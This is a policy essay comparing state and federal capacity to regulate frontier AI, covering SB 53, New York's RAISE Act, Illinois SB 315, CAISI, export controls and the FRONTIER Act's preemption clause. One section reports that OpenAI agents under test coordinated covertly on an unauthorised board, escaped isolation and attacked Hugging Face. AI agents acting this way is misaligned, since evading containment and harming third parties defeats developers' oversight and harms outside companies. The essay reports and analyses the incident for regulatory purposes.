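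Leaving the centre does not necessarily make a member less secure, and nobody has yet measured whether former members suffer more successful attacks. Kentucky left because it decided that membership wasn't worth the price. The centre's director says the quality of its warnings has held up, and its main sources of data have shrunk only slightly.

*CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* lists the grants, free tools and expert advice that CISA offers in place of the subsidy. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* claims that most of the threat information CISA sent to state and local governments came from those governments' own data, which MS-ISAC had collected. The non-profit has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, CISA depended on state and local governments for its warnings, just as they depended on CISA for help.

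A large state could easily replace $10 million, but not the other states' membership, which makes the warnings useful. This is a good reason for federal funding of shared services, but not for barring states from regulating.

### Health departments and laboratories

The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) surveyed state health agencies periodically from 2012 to 2022. ASTHO's *Who We Are* (2016) estimated that these agencies had the equivalent of 97,230 full-time staff in 2016, over 3,000 fewer than in 2012. That total is now mainly useful as history, because it predates both the hiring during the pandemic and the cuts since. It also excludes independent city and county departments, which do much of the contact tracing.

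ASTHO's surveys in the 2010s put the federal share of state health agencies' revenue at roughly half, but individual programmes could differ widely from that average. Much of the federal money paid for food for mothers and young children, while emergency preparedness depended heavily on a few CDC grants. SHADAC, a health policy research centre, nevertheless calls state governments the predominant source of public health funding. The two organisations probably count different things, since states also pass federal grants on to counties.

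The cancelled pandemic-era grants show the risk of this arrangement. ASPPH's *Friday Letter*, a newsletter from the association of public health schools, puts the total at over $12 billion, somewhat more than first reported. Some of that money was meant to improve disease monitoring and laboratories after the pandemic. The estimate measures the money withdrawn, not how many outbreaks health departments will miss or detect late.

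State laboratories depend on the CDC for tests as well as money. They test for anthrax and similar agents as part of the Laboratory Response Network, which the CDC helped to found in 1999 and supplies with test methods and materials. A state can order a sample tested, but its laboratory may need a federal test to do it. This weakens the claim that states can handle an engineered pathogen by themselves.

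### Breach laws and identity theft

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003 and made companies tell people when someone might have stolen their data. Other states soon copied it, but at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare the change in identity theft after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not yet done so.

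"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" found that state laws requiring disclosure of data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The benefit was modest, but states needed neither classified information nor a large agency to achieve it.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, because a letter about a breach may prompt a victim to complain. The laws also helped people in states that had not passed one. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 Californians of a breach, as California law required, and wrote to some 110,000 people elsewhere only after an outcry. Both problems would make the laws look less effective than they were. The laws could also look more effective than they were, because a state worried enough about identity theft to pass a notification law may have adopted other protections at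 about the same time, such as letting people freeze their credit.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2022) compared identity theft reports to the FTC from each state that adopted a law with those from a weighted mix of other states whose reports had previously followed a similar path. Requiring companies to notify consumers had little effect by itself. Where companies also had to notify a state regulator, identity theft reports fell by about 10 percent. That supports giving state regulators a role, although the states that required such notice may also have had more active attorneys general.

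Neither study evaluates Part 500. Its penalties show that DFS enforces the rule, but they do not show whether it prevents breaches. Comparing the number of reported breaches before and after 2017 would be misleading, because a rule that makes companies report attacks increases the number of known attacks even if it prevents some. A better study would compare licensed companies with similar companies outside the rule, but few good comparisons exist because the largest insurers and lenders usually want to do business in New York.

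These methods also need thousands of events. Identity theft is common enough for a study to detect a fall of 6 percent, but cyberattacks that shut down a regional grid are too rare for a comparable study to establish whether state or federal rules make them less likely.

### COVID-19 deaths by state

*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours* (Bollyky et al., 2023) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia from January 2020 to July 2022. It adjusted death rates for age and existing illness, then looked for statistical links with each state's policies, social conditions and health system. After the adjustment, Hawaii had 147 deaths per 100,000 people and Arizona had 581.

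Both states had police power over public health, and both could get the same federal vaccines, so a state's legal authority doesn't show that it will get good results.

State mandates went with lower infection rates, and higher vaccination went with fewer deaths. Poverty, less education and low trust between people went with worse outcomes. Spending on public health and the number of public health staff per person showed no clear link with infections or deaths, which is a warning against judging a state's competence by its budget and head count alone. (It doesn't follow that the money was wasted. States may have spent more where they already had more illness, and federal aid may have narrowed the differences.)

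The study is observational, so these links may have other causes. Governors often imposed mandates when infections were rising, which would make the mandates look less effective. People in states with strict rules may have been more careful even without them, which would make the rules look more effective. Hawaii, a group of islands, could screen arrivals in a way that Arizona could not. With only 51 places to compare, researchers can't fully separate these factors.

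The comparison also can't show whether the federal government would have done better than the states. Every state had to deal with the CDC's faulty test kits, so differences between states don't measure how many deaths that failure caused.

### Staff, money and access at the AI offices

Estimates of the budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) vary with what they include. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the congressional agreement, which gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026. *NIST Budget Update*, by the budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists $11 million and a request for $28 million in 2027. IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million, including part of a federal technology loan. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned tasks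 and $84 million for all of them.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's. The two funding ratios are roughly consistent, because Transformer counts the loan and the AP uses $10 million.

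CAISI's main advantage is its access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do if misused. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. State frontier AI laws require developers to hand over documents and incident reports, but not models for testing.

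But these agreements are voluntary, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on CAISI's findings. The White House removed one CAISI director in April after four days. The next lasted a few months, and in November the office still had no permanent leader. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press, the administration had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

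In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing them because outside researchers and companies used the results. A state agency that had relied on those reports instead of running its own tests would have stopped receiving them.

CAISI alone is not a fair measure of federal capacity. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency has far more experience with cyberattacks than any state. But outsiders can't easily check how well this part of the system works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finished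 in August.

State agencies' total budgets and staffing are easy to misread as measures of their capacity to oversee AI. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from frontier developers, is far larger than CAISI, with a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27 (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). But $2.2 billion of that budget comes from federal funds, and $2.4 billion goes to a programme that manages grants and disaster funding. These totals don't show how many employees can understand a report about a dangerous model, which is the relevant number. Totals for DFS need the same caution because its AI office is a small part of the department.

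Handling disclosure and testing models also require different resources. A few capable people can check whether a developer has published a safety plan and follow up on an incident report. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists, computing power and access to the model. CAISI is clearly ahead of the states on testing, despite its budget, but that is little evidence of who can handle disclosure.

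A state can also be limited by its own laws rather than its staffing. Bullock notes that xAI satisfies California's law with a bare-bones safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. A larger office in Sacramento couldn't fix that, because the legislature chose a light rule. New York's financial regulator, DFS, has some power to write more detailed rules, but Bullock doubts it can use that power on Californian software companies as well as the Commerce Department could. He may be right, but the FTC borrowed from DFS's Part 500, which counts against his broader claim that no state agency can realistically match federal rulemaking.

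A small state office is no more evidence that New York or California lacks the power to regulate AI than CAISI's $10 million budget is evidence that Congress lacks it. A small office is, however, a good reason for a state's legislature to choose duties that the office can enforce.

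## State frontier AI laws and the federal response so far

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly impose duties that a small office could enforce. A developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, follow it and report certain accidents. Bullock considers the transparency provisions of the three laws substantially identical, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls New York's law a replica of California's.

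New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. The version Bores defended included a duty to withhold dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In early 2026, they passed amendments that removed that duty, lowered the penalties and replaced much of the text with California's. The act is now easier to defend under the dormant Commerce Clause, but it offers less of the protection Bores argued for.

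### Biological and cyber catastrophe in the state laws

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
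- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without using an AI model.

The biological part covers the case that worries people most, an amateur who makes a pathogen with a model's help. The cyber part is narrower than it looks, because it can cover a blackout if a model attacks a power grid on its own, but probably not if a hacker oversees the attack and directs the model at each step. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, warned of such attacks in the debate over the first bill, but SB 53 covers only some of them.

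The cyber emergencies that states have handled so far also fall far below these thresholds. Saint Paul's immediate response to its 2025 cyberattack cost $2.5 million, compared with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53.

### What developers must publish and report

The table compares the main duties. The heaviest apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations.

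| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in DFS | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Agency power to write detailed rules | Very little | Some | None stated |
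| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Set by the act |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in July 2026 |

A safety framework under SB 53 must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft and how it responds to accidents. The company must publish a shorter report whenever it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California's emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

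Of the three states, only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but few such standards exist yet for AI safety. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing their clients as little trouble as possible, since the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write stricter rules. His criticism is plausible, though an auditor that approves anything would risk lawsuits after a disaster.

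California and New York gave this work to agencies that already handled similar dangers. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes, so incident reports go to officials who can alert hospitals or utilities. The public can also send it reports, as UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* points out. New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which enforces the state's Part 500 cybersecurity rules.

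The new laws don't give these agencies the licensing power that helps the older system work. DFS learned of the break-ins at Rocket Mortgage by sending examiners to the company, which needed a DFS licence. A developer doesn't need New York's approval to train or sell a model. Large developers must file an ownership statement with the new office and help fund it, which is closer to registration than to a licence. California relies partly on developers' employees for information, and protects those who report serious dangers.

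The penalties are modest as well. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

### The record to December 2026

By December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, had a record to examine, and most of that record was secret. The state keeps incident reports confidential, and its emergency office does not have to publish anonymous totals before January 2027, so outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have sent, if any. No penalty under the law had become public by early December.

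The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first obvious test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

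Whether this triggered a duty to report depends on SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts. Two of them, the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, count only if someone dies or is physically injured. Nobody reported any injuries. A third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion by any public account.

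Whether the remaining part of the definition applies is arguable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so that exception probably doesn't apply. A secret message board and a coordinated break-in look like evasion of controls, but OpenAI could reply that its agents broke the rules without deceiving anyone. If the definition did apply, OpenAI had to report by 4 August. Nothing public shows whether it did, or whether California thought it had to.

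This is a serious weakness in SB 53. Hundreds of agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, and a competent lawyer could still advise the developer that it had nothing to report within 15 days. OpenAI would probably have had to address the episode in its next quarterly summary of internal risks, but the public can't see those summaries either.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If OpenAI's framework promised a level of containment that the company didn't provide, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if nobody had to report the attack. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so in the suit it announced against OpenAI in November, California would need to show a broken promise, a missing report or a false statement, or else rely on a different law.

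Other states are considering similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told officials to study independent verification but imposes no duties on developers.

### Federal pressure without a statute

Federal officials have stopped one such bill with a letter that had no legal force. Representative Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and would have required a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and a right for whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it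 was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter probably worked because Republicans control Utah's legislature and did not want to defy a Republican president. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists this kind of pressure on Republican allies as one of the administration's main tactics, along with asking Congress to preempt state AI laws and using an executive order.

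Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, binds federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. It created the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Another provision denies states with "onerous" AI rules the federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. The threat of losing that money may influence a poor state more than a lawsuit would, although a state could challenge the provision on the ground that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants.

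The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement has even less force, because even a final version would only give the agency's view, which a court would not have to accept. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the draft, which addresses when federal law displaces state AI laws. The draft used Colorado's AI Act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reports. That repeats the ordinary rule of conflict preemption, so the dispute is over whether a conflict exists. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

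Colorado's 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to block it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

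The suits may have helped to change the law, but they did not resolve any constitutional question. They also concerned discrimination, where a state regulates how businesses treat its residents, rather than pathogens or cyberattacks. By late November, neither the task force's work nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling, so no court has tested the constitutional version of the exclusivity claim against any of the three frontier laws.

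### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which have immediate legal effect, to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model with advanced cyber abilities. Export controls can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

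No state has a power like this. A state might try to ban a model within its borders, but a state law restricting which foreigners could use an American product would have much the same problem as Oregon's inheritance law in *Zschernig*. California's SB 53 doesn't let officials withdraw a model from anyone, and New York's act no longer requires developers to withhold one.

The order is therefore good evidence that the federal government can act faster and more widely than a state when a released model turns out to be dangerous, but weaker evidence that it can do so competently. Bullock says the government seemed to be caught by surprise, used authorities that were never designed for AI and may not have supported the decision, and gave Anthropic no due process. He takes no position on whether the vulnerability behind the decision was serious enough to justify it.

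The order also did not replace anything in the state laws. It stopped access to one model but did not require Anthropic or its rivals to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

### The June draft and its three-year limit

Eight days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for frontier developers with sections on research, education and cybersecurity. According to Bullock, some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53, which counts against the claim that states lack the knowledge to write such rules.

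In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, such as training and testing. The preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal transparency and auditing duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Unless Congress renewed them, developers would have returned to state rules alone.

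The draft's preemption went well beyond catastrophic risk. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists other California provisions that the draft would displace, namely a law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. Bullock feared that courts would read the clause even more broadly, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He was willing to give up the three state frontier laws in exchange for strong federal equivalents, but not every state law on AI development.

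On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also objected, asking Congress to remove the clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that the signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, so opposition to preemption was bipartisan at state level.

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills and put the frontier safety duties into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Trahan and two members from each party as co-sponsors. This bill's preemption clause has no time limit.

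Press reports have sometimes confused the two texts. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) correctly attributed the three-year limit to the June draft. But on 2 December, Keith reported that Fiefia had criticised a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", telling a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia had signed the June letter against the draft, so he was probably thinking of the draft's limit. If H.R. 9925 passed as introduced, states would be excluded until Congress changed the law.

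### The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

The text of section 9 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begins by defining three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their policies and test results;
- audits and other outside checks on how they manage those risks, including any certification or approval that a state might demand before a release;
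- what they report to governments about safety and security incidents.

No state or local government may then "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of these subjects.

The sponsors mean this clause to displace existing state laws. Their *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. But because the clause includes the word "new", California could argue that it doesn't cover the state's duties, which have existed since January 2026. A developer would answer that a state can only "enforce" a law it already has, and that the sponsors named SB 53 as a target. The developer has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

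The clause also covers more AI models than the federal duties that would replace state rules. The bill's incident-reporting duty applies only to frontier developers, whose general-purpose models exceed 10^26 operations, but its ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". If someone stole a specialised protein-design model that a small company had trained, the company would have no duty to report the theft under the federal act, and a state apparently could not impose one. This gap matters particularly for biological risks, because specialised biological models can be dangerous while using far less computing power than a frontier model.

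The bill's timing creates another gap, because the state duties would become unenforceable before their federal replacements existed. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that promotes outside audits and otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal ones are ready, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases.

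In exchange, the bill goes further than state laws on several points. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that it cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and that most of its definitions of a critical safety incident don't require any harm, so loss of control over a model would be enough. Under these rules, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by about 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such a break-out was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

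The bill's definition of catastrophe is also wider than California's. It keeps the state's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but covers help with cyber weapons as well as with biological and other weapons. The federal definition would therefore cover a hacker's use of a model to write code for an attack on the power grid, even if the hacker directed the model throughout.

States would still help enforce federal duties but would not set their own, somewhat like state worker-safety inspectors under an approved plan. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, unless the U.S. attorney general had already sued over the same violation. California might collect larger penalties than it can under SB 53.

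Section 8 of the bill would replace improvised actions like the one against Fable 5. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing within weeks and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground through another process.

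That last rule binds only federal officials. Section 9 covers disclosure, audits and reports, not orders to switch a model off, so the bill as introduced would not expressly forbid the emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with section 8, especially if the Commerce Secretary had examined the same model and left it running.

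### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published her outline for turning section 9 into a floor, meaning developers would have to meet the federal rules everywhere and any stricter rules a state added. This would reverse the original bill's promise to prevent a patchwork of state rules through "a uniform national standard", as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calls it.

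Under a floor, California's 15-day deadline would be preempted because it is weaker than 72 hours. Illinois's audit requirement would be harder to compare, because the bill also requires audits but sets different rules for who may do them and what they must examine. A state law could be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, so somebody would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. Congress gave that decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for financial data. Trahan had not released the bill's full text by late November, so it was unclear who would decide for AI.

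The bill may also lose its Republican author because of the rewrite. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. At the start of December, the bill was still awaiting action in the House, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office on 3 January 2027. Trahan would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers.

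## Whether the comparison carries over to AI developers

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, defenders of the state laws will keep pointing to the laboratories, banks and hospitals that states already regulate. They conclude from the comparison that states have the legal authority to regulate companies whose models could make biological and cyber attacks easier, and that states should use it. Most of the objections are to the second conclusion.

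### One model for every state

Boston can inspect a laboratory in Boston, and Maine can monitor a nurse who lives in Maine. If either government is too strict, most of the harm is local. But a rule about how to train a frontier model affects customers everywhere, as Frazier argues. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) add an economic reason: only a very large market can repay the cost of training such a model.

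Ball and Rozenshtein were writing about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. It would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that a model could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein sort AI rules into three kinds: rules for models, such as licences and mandatory safety standards; rules for particular uses, such as AI in insurance; and rules for conduct, such as a fraud law that applies with or without AI. They want Congress to bar states from making rules for models but leave them most of their power over uses and conduct.

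The best reply is Part 500, New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies. When New York makes a lender in Detroit use multi-factor authentication, the lender's customers in Michigan get the same protection. National companies have been subject to the rule since 2017, and no court has struck it down because of its effects outside New York.

But Part 500 governs how a company protects itself, not what it sells. A lender's stronger login doesn't make a mortgage worse for a borrower in Ohio, whereas a state rule that made a model refuse questions about virology would give a biologist there a worse product. The comparison with Part 500 therefore supports requiring developers to write a safety plan, guard a model against theft and report accidents, but it gives little support to rules about what a model may do.

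A state could try to get around this by banning the sale of models not trained in a particular way, much as California bans the sale of some pork. It could do so only while Congress stays out of the subject. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal meat law displaced a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If Congress barred states from regulating AI development, a court would probably treat such a sales ban as a command to developers.

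### People who cannot vote in California

Ball and Rozenshtein think the most fundamental problem is democratic. One state may disagree with the rest of the country about how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. Most of the leading developers are in California, so its legislature could decide for all Americans, most of whom have no vote there. They say they are more optimistic than the people who fear catastrophe, but they would object to California making the decision even if those people were right.

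One reply is that other states' residents also live with the consequences when nobody regulates. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital in Buffalo, New York has to find beds for the patients, and New Yorkers had no vote on how a San Francisco company tested the model. California may even be too lenient, because it collects a great deal of tax from AI companies and their employees, and people in Ohio can't vote against that leniency either.

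This reply gives New York a good reason to want precautions, but it doesn't entitle New York to choose the level of risk for Texas. How much that matters depends on what New York requires. A Texan loses almost nothing when New York makes a developer publish a safety plan, but loses a useful tool if New York makes the developer withhold the model. Ball and Rozenshtein have the better argument about orders to withhold a model.

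The current state laws avoid such orders, but California may go further. In *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, Varona (2026) reports that the state's November recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and emergency powers. Ball and Rozenshtein would reserve mandatory safety standards to Congress.

### Classified evidence

Ball and Rozenshtein also ask how state legislators who cannot see classified intelligence could weigh safety against harm to an industry that matters in international competition. The difficulty is greater for weapons, because whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous depends partly on what hostile governments and terrorist groups already know and which step they are stuck on. Without that intelligence, a state official reading a developer's test results might not recognise a dangerous answer.

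A developer doesn't need classified information to publish its safety plan, and a state doesn't need it to check that the plan exists or that an incident report arrived on time. A 2010 executive order also lets governors see classified information without a background investigation, and federal agencies can sponsor clearances for other state officials.

This reply doesn't work for testing dangerous capabilities, because a clearance lets an official read what a federal agency chooses to share but doesn't let a state run its own tests. States are even less able to administer export controls, because deciding which foreigners may use a model requires intelligence about them and a foreign policy towards their governments.

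Secrecy also limits disclosure laws. California lets developers remove details from their published documents to protect national security, and the FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions. This is sensible, since a full account of a model's failures could help an attacker. But a state official without the relevant intelligence would have trouble judging whether a developer had made a redaction for national security or for its own benefit.

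### Rules and audits

Bullock argues that Congress should start building federal capacity to regulate AI now, because an agency can't acquire the necessary skills in a few months. He thinks AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country may need demanding regulation. In his view, only the federal government has the resources for this and can realistically be trusted, constitutionally and practically, with such complex national security projects.

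The June discussion draft shows what he has in mind. It would have made CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, a regulator and authorised $100 million a year for it. CAISI would have licensed outside auditors, revoked the licences of bad ones, and written rules on conflicts of interest and what an audit must cover. The Commerce Department could have set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety documents. The Illinois audit law has no similar provisions.

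States could adopt someone else's standard, as Cambridge did with the federal guidelines on DNA research. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, suggested that auditors could draw on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He also said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Until someone does, states have no audit standard to adopt. Keith reports that Fiefia told the same panel that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits and worried about auditors whom companies choose and pay, but wanted to avoid expanding government. Those aims conflict, because someone has to check the auditors.

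Bullock is right about what the federal government could do on audits and detailed rules, but he acknowledges that it might not do it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, and Bullock notes that the draft didn't clearly require developers to fix the problems auditors found. Bullock's argument for building federal capacity also doesn't require Congress to remove state laws in the meantime, and he opposes broad removal of those laws.

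### Conflicting duties

Schruers's best example of conflict comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting how they collect or keep the personal information that could prove someone's age. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small businesses will leave states where compliance is too hard. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

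CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence of what a few duties on the largest developers would cost.

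Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the cost of complying with laws like SB 53 is negligible for such companies. He adds that he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. He is probably right about the cost, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to find much evidence either way.

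States can also reduce conflict by copying each other. Electrical outlets, which Ball and Rozenshtein cite as something the country had to standardise nationally, were standardised without a federal outlet law. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, and state and local governments adopt it. California, New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach to safety frameworks. Where their deadlines differ, a developer can meet them all by meeting the shortest.

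But copying doesn't help when two duties contradict each other. Suppose one state ordered developers to keep records of dangerous conversations for investigators, and another ordered them to delete all conversations after 30 days to protect privacy. A developer might not be able to tell which state's law applied to a particular user. No state has to keep its law similar to other states' laws, and a legislature reacting to a disaster may not try to.

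### Waiting for Congress

Defenders of state laws often cite federal inaction. In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) describes states as regulators of first resort and counts at least 19 that have passed comprehensive consumer privacy laws since 2018. Congress has not passed one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he rejected the idea that California has no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

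Ball and Rozenshtein reply that Congress may have *chosen* not to act. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group proposed $32 billion for AI research and prioritized enforcing existing laws over writing new rules for models. The group asked committees only to work out when testing before release might be necessary. Neither main presidential candidate campaigned for safety rules on models. On this view, a state that acts where Congress has not is overriding a national decision.

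The argument was reasonable in 2024 but has weakened since. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If inaction counts as a decision, then so does refusing to exclude the states. (Neither has any legal force, because Congress makes law by passing statutes. The senators also had many reasons for their votes, including child safety.)

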